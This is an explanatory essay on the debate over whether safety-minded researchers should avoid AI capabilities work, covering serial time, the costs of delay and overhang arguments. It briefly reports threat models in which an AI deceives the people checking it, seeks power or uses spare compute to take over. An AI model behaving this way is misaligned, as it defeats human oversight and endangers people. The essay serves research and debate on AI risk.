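# Why safety-motivated researchers stop advancing AI capabilities, and what work they still accept

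## What is capabilities work, and where does the objection to it come from?

Capabilities work is research or engineering meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems more generally capable, for example by training larger language models, improving reasoning or planning, or reducing the cost of training. Safety research, such as testing whether a model deceives its users, is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment research, which aims to make systems pursue what people intend. Some researchers who fear that advanced AI could end in catastrophe refuse to do capabilities work, mainly because they want more time to learn how to make such systems safe.

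The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems at a given time. A company pushes the frontier when it trains a model more capable than any rival's, but not when it builds a travel-booking service on last year's model. Timelines are estimates of how long it will take AI to reach some dangerous or transformative level. Often that level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary.

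A capabilities externality is an unintended gain in general capabilities from work done for safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is an example. People rate a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards the kind of answer they rate highly. This helps the model do what its users intend, which also makes a chatbot a better product. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on training models with feedback from specialists, aims to improve this kind of training for the sake of safety, but concedes that success might also make leading systems more capable and so hasten the risk that motivated the work.

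Definitions of "capabilities" vary. *Anonymous advice*, a collection of expert opinion from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, uses the word for making AI better at some specific skills, which would include making a program read X-rays more accurately. People who object to capabilities work are mostly concerned with general ability, especially at the frontier.

The objection comes from a fear that people could lose control of a system more capable than themselves. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) listed several ways this could happen. Developers might train a system on a faulty stand-in for what people want, and a strong system might pursue it to extremes. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a system with many goals has a reason to acquire it. A system that is good at deception could hide all this from the people checking it. They also gave a rough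 formula for risk, hazard times exposure times vulnerability, divided by the ability to cope. They pointed out that the ability to cope may be zero after a loss of control over a strong AI, in which case trial and error would not work. Hendrycks and Mazeika called these hazards speculative and cited some single-digit percentage estimates of existential risk from AI (the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's potential) over the next century. Others who share the worry are far gloomier. One expert who answered 80,000 Hours wrote that nobody has any plan for preventing AGI from destroying the world.

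Speed matters to these people because AI may start to do research itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, forecasts that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months, with AI takeover among the dangers. On that view, capabilities work leaves people less time to study safety at an ordinary human pace before such AI exists. The same AI might also speed up safety research, which is one reason people who accept the forecast still disagree about the value of delay.

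### The order of inventions

The objection grew out of a more general idea about the order in which technologies arrive, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that a ban probably won't stop people from developing a technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential, because the world contains many independent powers and fairly little surveillance. An imperfect ban is good enough for some technologies, but a single breach could be fatal if the technology is a self-replicating weapon. People can still influence how fast various technologies develop, and perhaps in what sequence. Bostrom therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that make other technologies less hazardous. For example, vaccines and sensors should come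 before new biological weapons, and defences against destructive nanobots before the nanobots.

In the next part of his paper, Bostrom put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to speed up. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early would help against other threats, particularly nanotechnology. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen responded to this passage by objecting that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He also suspected that few people would now count work on it as protective.

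Nielsen also complained more broadly that well-informed people disagree about what is defensive at all. A missile shield protects a country, but it may also tempt that country to strike first because it no longer fears retaliation. He concluded that people should keep re-examining whether a line of work is protective, and should draw on independent judges when they do. The principle alone therefore doesn't establish that more capable AI is dangerous rather than protective. That requires a separate argument, and Nielsen thought it at least plausible that humanity will need superintelligence for its own defence.

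Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made that argument part of the principle. According to a post written for Convergence Analysis, they thought Bostrom's version was too narrow, because a good outcome from AI depends partly on solving problems in decision theory and the theory of value, and those solutions are not technologies. They recommended "differential intellectual progress", which favours intellectual progress of every kind that reduces risk over progress that increases it. Applied to AI, it meant that safety work should outpace capabilities work, so that the first superhuman AI is safe. Brian Tomasik went further, arguing that technology as a whole increases risk on average and tentatively suggesting that the social sciences be sped up relative to it.

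Muehlhauser and Salamon's recommendation concerns whether safety methods are ready before dangerous AI arrives. Suppose a project makes safety methods ready *a* months sooner and dangerous AI arrive *b* months sooner. The project helps if *a* is greater than *b*, even though it speeds up AI. Refusing all capabilities work is therefore stricter than the principle behind it. To justify it on that principle, a researcher must also believe that capabilities projects typically do little for safety, or that people are bad at estimating *a* and *b* when their own careers are at stake.

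Twenty years after Bostrom's paper, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) gave the idea a fuller academic treatment. It took as its model climate policy, in which governments both restricted fossil fuels and helped low-emission alternatives arrive sooner. Co-author Anders Sandberg gives the paper's definition in a chapter of the same name: "leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". He describes three kinds of protective technology. Some make the risky technology itself safer, as carbon capture does for a power plant, some defend against it, and some replace it.

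The approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can also change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues found only that both are "sometimes viable", and they came to present the idea itself more modestly. An earlier version of the preprint calls it a "responsible innovation principle", while the revised version calls it a "consideration", one lens among others. They had also changed the name by the time the work appeared in a journal as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

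Sandberg's chapter also surveys attempts to ban or restrict technologies, from margarine to blinding lasers. He found none that was watertight. Bans worked better where the technology needed large, visible infrastructure or few people wanted it. But he noticed that research is easier to restrain than technologies, because researchers mostly work in the open, inside organisations that want to obey the law and care about funding and prestige. This is some reason to think a profession's attitudes can affect the pace of a field.

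### How it became a norm for AI researchers

Sandbrink and colleagues had governments, funders and companies in mind, but AI safety researchers applied the same reasoning to their own choice of projects. Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that naive attempts to advance safety can backfire, and urged researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. They also provided a questionnaire for researchers to fill in about their safety papers.

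Such a questionnaire appears at the back of *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), a paper on finding errors in models whose answers people cannot check directly. One question is how the work improves safety more than capabilities, and the paper's answer is "We intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper." That year, the alignment researcher Nate Soares published *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*, addressed to everyone pushing the frontier for its own sake.

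When a community values safety research, people have a reason to describe other work as safety research. *Safetywashing* (2024) argues that work from a safety team or a famous safety researcher often gets the label by default, and that companies present capabilities advances as progress on safety. It recommends that researchers concentrate on methods that improve safety in ways that making the model larger would not.

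### Why people dispute the norm

Capabilities work is hard to separate from safety work, for two reasons given by 80,000 Hours. Some forms of safety work are intertwined with capabilities work, and many of the available ways to learn enough about AI to contribute to safety are jobs that advance capabilities. The organisation asked 22 people about such jobs, choosing people it considered well informed and knew to hold a range of views, and eleven replied. Because the sample was chosen for variety, the replies show how widely informed people disagree but not which view most of them hold.

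One respondent wrote that, given that capabilities are already outpacing alignment, the direct effect of capabilities work is "to hasten the destruction of everything", and that this far outweighs any indirect benefit. Another found the line between safety and capabilities so fuzzy that it often should not guide action. Interpretability (research into what a model's internal computations represent and do) and robustness (reliability under unusual or hostile conditions) plausibly serve both. This respondent added that even a pure gain in safety can do harm, for instance by encouraging a company to release a model it would otherwise have judged too risky.

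Some safety research depends on capable models, but not all of it does. A third respondent gave the example of debate, a proposed method in which AI systems help people evaluate answers, which can't be tried properly until models are fairly capable. The same respondent observed that the limits of existing models don't especially hold back much current alignment research, including theoretical work and interpretability. A researcher who defends capabilities work by saying that safety research needs it should therefore be able to say which safety project needs which ability.

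The other source of dispute is where safety researchers work. In 2022 the essayist Scott Alexander compared AI safety to an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental activists all went to the same parties, with Exxon and Shell on the capabilities side and Greenpeace on the safety side. Two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies advancing capabilities. People worried about safety had also helped found the leading companies, and safety researchers had left OpenAI to start Anthropic, which they billed as more careful.

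People inside these companies might prefer to compare themselves with aircraft engineers, who see no contradiction between building aeroplanes and keeping them from crashing. Which comparison fits depends on whether developers can learn to make advanced AI safe while building it. The history of aviation will offer little reassurance to someone who believes that the first serious AI failure could be the last, and that nobody yet knows how to prevent it. But some safety researchers cannot do their work without a frontier model, whereas an environmentalist can design a wind turbine without owning an oil well. Alexander himself did not recommend breaking with the companies. They paid for good safety teams and gave them access to the latest models, and he expected a campaign of shame to do the most harm to the firms most susceptible to shame.

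### Three different claims

People who say that safety-minded researchers should "stay out of capabilities" may mean any of these:

- Do not do capabilities work directly.
- Avoid safety research that also helps capabilities.
- Do not work for companies that build frontier systems.

A researcher can break any one of these rules while keeping the others. An academic who publishes a cheaper way to train large models has done capabilities work without joining a frontier company. A researcher who tests models for deception at OpenAI has joined a frontier company but may never do capabilities work. An independent interpretability researcher may publish an insight that helps someone else design a better model.

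The case against direct capabilities work needs the fewest assumptions. It requires only that catastrophe is more likely if advanced AI arrives earlier, and that the person's work speeds up that arrival at least a little without a larger benefit elsewhere. Critics dispute even these. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* lists, among common reasons for not trying to slow AI, the view that fast progress is better for safety because it makes development smoother.

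Ruling out safety research with side effects also requires showing that those side effects outweigh the gain in safety. Soares exempted people whose alignment work advances capabilities as a regretted by-product. The respondent who mentioned debate advised researchers to discuss such projects with others beforehand, and thought most of these discussions should end with a decision to go ahead. A single project that does not aim to advance capabilities probably advances them very little compared with the many projects that do.

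The rule against working for frontier companies covers people whose own tasks may be harmless. A commenter on Soares's request advised a job-seeker that building applications on existing AI was acceptable, but that writing user interfaces or running infrastructure for a company that advances capabilities was not. One of the experts who replied to 80,000 Hours took nearly the opposite view of early careers, saying that a junior employee probably gains more in skill than they add in harm. But the expert also warned that people at these companies tend to start believing alignment will be fairly easy, and attributed much of this to motivated reasoning and the wish to fit in. Someone could turn down a job because of that warning without believing that one more employee would make AI arrive sooner.

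## Why would more time before powerful AI be worth having?

A researcher who gives up capabilities work in order to gain time must think that the time is worth having. The usual argument has four steps:

1. Learning how to make advanced AI safe takes time.
2. AI may become dangerous before people have learned it.
3. So a later arrival of dangerous AI would lower the risk of catastrophe.
4. Capabilities work brings that arrival nearer, and so uses up time that safety research needs.

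Someone could accept (1) and (2) and still reject (3). Extra time lowers the risk only if people use it for safety work they would not otherwise have finished, and only if the wait doesn't expose them to other dangers just as large.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, defended the first three steps in a 2026 essay on capability restraint, the deliberate slowing or halting of the development of more capable AI. He thinks of AI development as a series of stages, at each of which people need enough time to make sure that the next systems they build won't destroy humanity. If they run out of time at any stage, they fail. Some opponents of restraint admit that in some realistic cases humanity survives only by slowing down a lot, and Carlsmith objects that their plan for those cases amounts to dying. He also wants AI systems to do much of the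 safety research, because human researchers are scarce and slow, but he points out that the amount of time those systems get still matters.

Most of his essay concerns companies and governments, which could delay AI by years. A single researcher who stops advancing capabilities would delay it far less. But the value of delay still matters to the researcher's choice, because if a year's delay for everyone is good or harmful on balance, a day's delay for everyone presumably is too.

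How much time safety research needs depends on how hard alignment is. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* discusses a graph by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah that compares possible levels of difficulty with well-known problems. In increasing order of difficulty, these include building a steam engine, the Apollo Moon programme, and P vs NP, an unsolved problem in computer science. If developers only have to train away easily detected bad behaviour, alignment is no harder than the steam engine. The essay argues that there is little evidence against the Apollo level, but is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P vs NP. A few extra years would probably help most at the Apollo level, because developers might well manage without them at the steam-engine level, and they might achieve nothing at the P vs NP level.

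### Research that extra people cannot speed up

Soares (2022), in *A note about differential technological development*, argued that most research that advances both AI capabilities and alignment does more harm than good. Many researchers defend such work as good overall because it advances alignment more. Soares thinks this defence overlooks serial time, the calendar time a task needs because its steps must happen in order, however many people work on it.

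He illustrates this with a toy model. Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research:

- 900 person-years come in five-year chunks that people can work on side by side, so 180 people could finish them in five years.
- The other 100 come in four chunks of 25 years each. People can work on the four chunks at the same time, but nobody can finish any of them in less than 25 years.

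If AGI is 26 years away and all the work starts now, the long chunks, which take 25 years, finish with a year to spare. Now suppose a research project completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work but also brings AGI two years nearer. Although the project finishes 90% of alignment research and shortens the remaining time by less than 8%, AGI now arrives a year before the long chunks are done, which is why Soares calls the two lost years "a death sentence".

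The project also fails the test of differential progress, which requires it to bring safety methods forward by more months than it does dangerous AI. In the toy model, safety methods are ready only when the 25-year chunks are finished, so finishing everything else early doesn't bring them forward at all, while AGI comes 24 months sooner. A researcher who compares amounts of alignment and capabilities progress, in papers or person-years, will miss this.

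The two years are decisive, however, only because Soares put AGI 26 years away. If AGI were 40 years away, losing two years would still leave enough time, and if it were 15 years away, the long chunks would fail with or without the project. The loss changes the outcome only if AGI would otherwise arrive between 25 and 27 years from now. Someone who thought AGI equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 50 years would put the chance of that at 4%. That is a serious risk when failure means extinction, but a project with large enough benefits could be worth it.

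Soares says his real view is more complicated than the toy model. He also admits that decades of further alignment research would require AGI to arrive later than his median estimate. But he expects more time in the cases where things go well, and a plan for success has to work in those cases.

He thinks parts of alignment research will take a long time and can't be split among many people, because the field lacks the right concepts. Thousands of people can observe how existing systems behave at the same time, but he doubts that thousands could have produced general relativity faster than Einstein, or reworked algebraic geometry faster than Grothendieck. He also thinks that technical fields often grow up around slightly bad concepts, and that replacing them can take a new generation that has learned the old framework but is young enough to look for another. If alignment needs three rounds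 of this, five years won't be enough, no matter how large the field becomes.

In a later post, Soares added that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack": a talented newcomer tends to start a separate line of research, which does little to speed up anyone else's. If he is right, hiring cannot make up for lost years. More researchers would still help, because ten independent attempts are more likely than two to include a successful one.

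Soares expects a conscientious capabilities researcher to answer that alignment is hard partly because there is no artificial mind to study, and that once there is one, the best scientists of the day will turn to the problem. On this view, there may be few calendar years left by then but a great many researcher-years. Soares thinks this is too hopeful, because several groups will make the same discoveries, the key insights will probably be public, and excited people will persuade themselves that it is fine to carry on. Even if the scientists do turn to alignment, they can't fit decades of consecutive steps into a handful of years.

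### How good is the evidence for the serial claim?

Soares supports the claim with examples from the history of science and his impression of the field, but he offers no measurements. People had disputed a similar claim nine years earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), one of the first to write at length about the dangers of AI, asked in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* whether slower growth might improve the chance of friendly AI (FAI), meaning AI that is good for humanity. He leaned towards yes, because he thought unfriendly AI probably "parallelizes better and requires less serial depth of research".

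The argument against capabilities work depends on a difference like this between the two fields. If building AGI also required a few long chains of insight, most additional capabilities researchers would hardly speed it up, so most of those who refused the work would delay AGI very little.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered that Yudkowsky's argument required five claims to all be true. One was that serial depth is the main reason a theory of stable AI goals is harder to develop than unfriendly AI. Christiano gave none of the five more than an even chance, and all of them together less than 1%. Yudkowsky replied that almost anything, including events that have already happened, looks improbable when split into enough steps. He put the odds in favour of the serial claim at between 2:1 and 4:1, but conceded that it was the weakest part of his case. Christiano's estimate doesn't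 apply to Soares's argument, since one of the five claims concerned the effect of economic growth. But both men had thought about the problem for years and still disagreed widely, and neither had data that might have changed the other's mind.

Commenters on Soares's post raised the different problem that serial research may need capable models before it can start. One pointed to interpretability, where people can't make sense of the patterns detected by small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, but mostly can for much larger networks trained on photographs. If a 25-year chunk of research cannot begin until a certain model exists, work that makes both that model and AGI arrive two years sooner leaves just as much time for the research. This defence is much weaker if existing models are already good enough for the research to start. One of the experts who answered 80,000 Hours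 thought they were for much current alignment research.

Another commenter doubted that people can work out alignment from first principles, because human reasoning without feedback from reality tends to go badly wrong. On that view, 25 years of undisturbed theoretical work might produce a beautiful framework for the wrong problem. A third, who asked Soares for numbers, thought the most important period runs from when people understand roughly how AGI will work until strong superintelligence arrives, and guessed that each doubling of that period might be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future. The reply was that the period would probably have a negative length, because people will build superintelligence before they understand it.

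More time could be valuable even if safety research has no long series of steps that must be done in order. In the 2013 discussion, the computer engineer Wei Dai supposed that unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and that each year the world does ten units on unfriendly AI and one on friendly AI. Without economic growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35. Either way, researchers have finished only 100 of the 2,000 units of friendly AI work by then. The slower world is better off because it has about 65 more years in which something might change the ratio between the two kinds of work. Yudkowsky added that the movement most likely to change it was growing faster than the economy. Dai's argument requires no theory of how insight works, only a reason to expect safety's share of the effort to rise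 if people wait, which is easier to check.

### Does this still hold if AI does the research?

Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, thought that Yudkowsky had the effect of economic growth backwards. In *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, she pointed out that growth allows each person to do more in a working life. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have done in parallel, which helps research that is hard to divide. She compared this to slowing down time. AI tools could have the same effect. If software lets a theorist test an idea in an afternoon instead of a month, 25 years of serial work may be finished sooner.

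In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, objects to growth models in which doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. However many engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements, usually several times over. Similarly, an AI training run consists partly of calculations that must wait for earlier ones, so a developer with more computers can do more runs at once but cannot make each run shorter, although faster chips could.

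A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work. Trammell expects them to be easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy can start with everything the others know. But today's copies also share the same biases, and he suggests that Einstein and Bohr, who thought differently, may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein could have. This is similar to Soares's worry about a field stuck with the wrong concepts. Trammell thinks developers could eventually train AI teams to be more varied than human ones.

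He was writing about research in general, and AI research in particular, so the same limits could slow down capabilities as well as safety. His argument supports Carlsmith's claim that automated safety research would still need time, but it doesn't establish that the time has to come now. If AI systems eventually do a year's worth of human safety research every week, an extra month then could be worth more than an extra year today. In that case, refusing capabilities work today would matter less than being able to slow down later.

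Other preparations depend on political institutions, which AI may not speed up nearly as much. Carlsmith mentions using the time to prepare for biological attacks and AI-assisted authoritarianism, and to bring AI into society in a way that preserves checks and balances. Governments that wanted to restrain AI together would also need ways to verify what others were doing, such as technology for monitoring chips. AI labour might help design that technology, but Carlsmith thinks persuading people and governments to accept restraint is probably harder to hand over to large numbers of AI workers than alignment research is. Shorter timelines would therefore hurt this work even if technical safety research went quickly. He also warns that it is hard to say when a society is ready, and that these preparations are more likely than technical research to go backwards, for example if power becomes more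 concentrated during the wait.

### What does delay cost?

If people can build superintelligence safely, each year of delay does harm. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population, and safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Each year also brings a risk that something else, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation. Carlsmith puts that risk at about 0.1% a year.

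A short calculation shows how much safety progress would justify a year's delay. Let *p* be the probability that AI causes a catastrophe if people build superintelligence now, *d* the amount by which a year of safety research would reduce *p*, and *m* the background risk during that year. Suppose that safe superintelligence would remove the background risk, and that all that matters is living to see it. The chance of success is 1 − *p* without the delay and (1 − *m*)(1 − *p* + *d*) with it. The delay is worthwhile if

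*d* > *m*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *m*).

If *p* is 20%, a year of research has to reduce the risk from AI by about 0.6 percentage points to offset the risk to individuals, and by about 0.08 points to offset the risk to civilisation. Carlsmith's own rough figure is 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year. He thinks this would be quite easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades, because researchers would make the easiest improvements first.

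Nick Bostrom reached a less favourable conclusion in a 2026 analysis that Carlsmith discusses. Considering only the interests of people alive today, Bostrom found that they generally gain from a slow-down of at most a few years, beginning when developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe. He found this even where the initial risk is as high as 99%, because the benefit of waiting depends on how quickly the risk falls. He and Carlsmith disagree partly about the death rate. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and so a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which Carlsmith considers much too high. With *p* still at 20%, Bostrom's figure would raise the required improvement to about 2 percentage points a year.

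The larger disagreement is about how much weight to give future generations. Carlsmith gives them a lot, and they would lose everything if humanity went extinct but comparatively little if AI came a few years later. A researcher who cares mainly about people alive today has less reason to want a long delay, and might reasonably want none if safety research seemed to be making no progress. Carlsmith himself criticises advocates who would delay AI until there is a formal proof of safety, or who favour restraint even if the risk is 1% or less, without asking how much each further year would help.

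Background risks could also change during the wait. AI well short of superintelligence may make biological weapons easier to produce, and defences may not keep up. Carlsmith regards this as a reason for any pause to come earlier. The same AI might also make the world safer, and so reduce the risk of waiting.

If some developers pause, those who don't could catch up. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developer stopped, a rival with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and a rival with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects methods to improve more slowly during a general pause, when researchers would have less computing power for experiments. But he takes seriously the possibility that democracies would lose their lead to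 authoritarian states, and thinks discussions of AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off. He also mentions the danger of an overhang, in which untapped capability builds up during the delay and then emerges suddenly.

Carlsmith worries most that an international effort to restrain AI might give too much power to one project or government. This hardly applies to someone who simply stops doing capabilities work, since resigning gives no one new authority over others. But those who keep advancing capabilities still pose the danger that led the person to leave.

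## Could slower progress now mean faster progress later?

Carlsmith warns that untapped capability, or an overhang, could build up during a delay. That possibility is also a reason to worry less about faster progress now. If a researcher holds back an improvement today, someone else will probably make it later, when it can combine with everything else that has built up since. AI would then advance more slowly at first and more abruptly afterwards, perhaps too abruptly for safety research to keep up. Rohin Shah, who worked on alignment at DeepMind, discussed this argument in the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 post by the AI safety company Conjecture. He wrote that it was basically the only argument for advancing capabilities that people make to alignment researchers, then thought of two more, that geopolitics may get worse and that AGI may help with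 other dangers.

### Hardware, methods and undiscovered uses

A hardware overhang builds up when chips improve faster than developers put them to use. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) describes a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on capabilities progress that then ends completely. Chips get better during the ban, so the first developers to resume can train systems with much more computing power than anyone could have used before it. Capabilities might then grow extremely fast until they return to their old trend.

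An algorithmic overhang consists of training methods within reach that nobody has applied at scale. Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, cited it as an example. He argued that if safety researchers had avoided it, people would have kept underestimating language models, and progress would have sped up suddenly once they noticed their mistake.

Sometimes a finished model can already do something, but nobody has found out how to make it. Chain-of-thought prompting, asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, improved existing models without retraining. An overhang of this kind can close fastest, because anyone with access to the model can use the technique as soon as they hear of it. Using better chips takes longer, because a developer still has to buy them and carry out a long training run.

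Shah also worried that a misaligned AI might close the overhang itself, using the spare computing power and more efficient algorithms to take over more easily. Carlsmith is concerned that society might have to absorb several years of AI progress without having adapted to any of it.

### How much of the lost time comes back?

In a comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Christiano said it was plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring later stages of AI only half a year nearer. Progress also depends on investors committing more money, chips improving, people training for the field and companies building products. Impressive AI speeds these up, but by less than a year, because they take time of their own. The world would then lose a year now and get half a year back later. If a later year is worth twice as much as a present one, the loss and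 the gain cancel out.

Suppose we speed up AI by a year and later regain a fraction *r* of the year lost. If a later year is worth *v* times as much as a present one, the speedup has a net value of *rv* − 1 present years. It is beneficial if *v* is greater than 1/*r*.

| Part of the year that comes back (*r*) | Later years worth the same (*v* = 1) | Twice as much (*v* = 2) | Four times (*v* = 4) | Ten times (*v* = 10) |
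|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | +4 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | +0.5 | +2 | +6.5 |

If later years are worth no more than present ones, speeding up AI progress by a year now is harmful unless later progress slows by a full year. This holds in Soares's serial-time model, where a 25-year chain of research takes 25 years whenever it starts. Christiano thought later years were worth considerably more, because safety research becomes more useful and more people invest in it when dangerous systems are close. He guessed that most of the safety community's work at the time was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to catastrophe, though he allowed that the average ratio might be lower.

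Still, he claimed only that the overhang effect offsets much of the apparent harm of speeding AI up, not that safety researchers should do so. He thought faster progress probably went from good to bad around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. If someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, AI might have reached its 2023 level by 2018. By then, developers would have made the easy improvements and would already have been paying for larger training runs, so further progress would have been slower and the world would have had longer to respond.

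He was unsure about the date. He thought it fairly likely that he would later change his mind and decide that faster progress had still been beneficial in 2023, because safety work that year made so little difference compared with work on later systems. But he said that if catastrophically risky AI was very near, progress in 2023 could be significantly harmful.

Conjecture agreed that there had been a turning point, but put it at GPT-2, a year earlier. It did not think the field was bound to arrive at large, general-purpose language models. Researchers might instead have broken problems into parts and used smaller networks, which Conjecture considered safer. If so, an early success with language models helped commit the field to a worse path, and slower progress later would not undo that.

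The value of *r* depends on how technologies improve. Conjecture argued that AI progress looks exponential in its early stages, so a small gain now brings catastrophe much nearer. Shah replied that exponential growth does not have this effect. If capability grows as *e*^(*kt*), a gain equal to one month of the field's progress brings every later milestone one month nearer, however distant it is. On this model *r* is zero, and the world loses exactly the time it appears to lose. For the loss to be larger, progress would have to speed itself up more than exponential growth does, for instance because impressive results attract investors who would otherwise have stayed away.

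A commenter from AI Impacts had roughly tested such models on historical data. If each technology has an underlying trend that depends only on time, progress should slow after an unusually large advance until the trend catches up. If advances instead arrive at random and add up, a large one makes all later milestones arrive earlier. In data on AI and other technologies, a large advance seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress. This is only weak evidence against Christiano's half-year, because the commenter described the work as "super preliminary", with limited data and no rigorous statistics.

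### Learning early what AGI will look like

In *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn’t discussed more* (2022), Kaj Sotala gave a different reason to want capabilities research early. He had given up research on AI strategy because he couldn't tell whether any of his assumptions about AGI would hold. He thought alignment researchers had a similar problem and needed capabilities research to learn how AGI works. He thought it better to do that research while limited computing power and limited knowledge of the brain still keep it slow. If people put it off, a sudden burst of progress might leave no time to use what they learned to make AGI safe.

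Sotala's example was deep learning, the use of large, many-layered neural networks, which transformed AI in the 2010s. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, was studying language models, hoping to learn about later systems. If deep learning had arrived later and then developed faster, Redwood would have had less time for this work. Sotala also noticed that InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, made up confident answers to questions it could not answer, which gave its developers a commercial reason to study something close to deception.

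One commenter framed the argument as a choice between two futures. In the first, researchers have ten years before AGI, but only in the last two can they study the kind of system that will become AGI. In the second, they have six years and can study that kind of system throughout. The second future has eight fewer years without such systems and four more with them, which is Christiano's exchange rate of two to one. It is therefore better only if a year with such systems is worth more than twice as much as a year without them.

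Faster progress can replace uninformed years of safety research with informed ones only until the right kind of system exists. Another commenter suspected that Sotala's argument had been stronger earlier, since powerful language models already gave safety researchers plenty to do. If AGI will descend from today's language models, faster progress now shortens the time researchers have to study such models before AGI arrives.

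Other readers doubted that capabilities research teaches people much about how AI works. One compared it to designing an engine, finding that it runs surprisingly well, and never putting a thermometer inside to find out why. Sotala answered that nobody can fit sensors to an engine before building it. He expected researchers to pay more attention to theory once tinkering stopped producing easy gains.

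### Which bottleneck comes last?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied to this kind of argument in *“Endgame safety” for AGI* (2023). He uses "endgame safety" to mean safety work that people do just before, or even after, they have AGI algorithms that could get irreversibly out of control. He agrees that this work is essential but sees no reason to hurry towards it, because the endgame will come anyway. He argues that bringing it forward by some number of years is like having every alignment researcher hibernate for that long and then go back to work.

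Shah objected that this misrepresented Sotala, who had claimed that early capabilities research would make the final period longer. Byrnes then replied that Sotala's claim depends on guessing which bottlenecks people will meet on the way to AGI, and in what order.

If hardware is the last bottleneck, finding the right algorithms early can give researchers years to study weak versions of AGI while chips slowly improve. If the chips are already good enough and only the algorithms are missing, powerful AI follows quickly whenever someone finds them, so capabilities research just makes it arrive sooner.

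Byrnes expects the second of these, because he thinks existing chips are far more powerful than AGI would need once people know how to build it. He admits that this is controversial, and someone who expects AGI to come from ever larger language models has more reason to regard hardware as the last bottleneck. He illustrates how hard the guessing is with an example from Sotala's post, which lists better neuroscience among the things that would make a delayed endgame dangerously fast. Byrnes points out that someone who wants to reach the endgame early could just as well call for more neuroscience now.

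He also gives reasons to doubt that later years are worth so much more. Researchers in the endgame will know more about AGI, but less careful rivals may be about to deploy their own systems. It takes years to build tools, train new people and persuade a profession of a counterintuitive idea. If the researchers discover that their whole approach is unsafe, they may not have time to start again. All of this lowers *v* in the calculation above.

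### When would closing an overhang clearly help?

Conjecture's main objection was that people cannot close an overhang without discovering capabilities, which itself speeds up AI. Shah answered that Christiano would agree. Discovering a capability earlier leaves less time for alignment research but also less untapped capability, and Christiano was asking how the two effects compare.

Another commenter stated two conditions under which closing an overhang is obviously good:

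- It is extremely likely that someone will close it sooner or later.
- Closing it early has no effect on later capabilities, beyond the ones it uncovers.

The commenter imagined a world where AGI is certain to arrive in exactly *X* years. Pressing a button makes *X*/2 years of capabilities research happen instantly, then stops all such research for *X*/2 years, after which it resumes as if nothing had happened. AGI arrives on the same date, but safety researchers have much better models to work with during the pause. At the opposite extreme, an overhang might be the only remaining barrier to AGI, in which case closing it would mean building AGI.

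A cheap and fairly obvious method such as RLHF plausibly meets the first condition. Christiano thought that holding back such methods gains especially little, because developers can adopt them quickly whenever they choose. The second condition is much harder to meet, because it requires that nobody spends more after seeing an impressive demonstration or gets a new idea from using the better model. Conjecture argued that chain-of-thought prompting had made models visibly more powerful and so attracted attention and money. The commenter concluded that it is more prudent to leave an overhang alone without confidence that both conditions hold.

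### What has happened in practice?

Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the AI Impacts study, searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for overhangs. He looked for cases where an outside event interrupted a steady trend, and rapid growth followed because something the technology depended on had improved in the meantime. He found no good examples.

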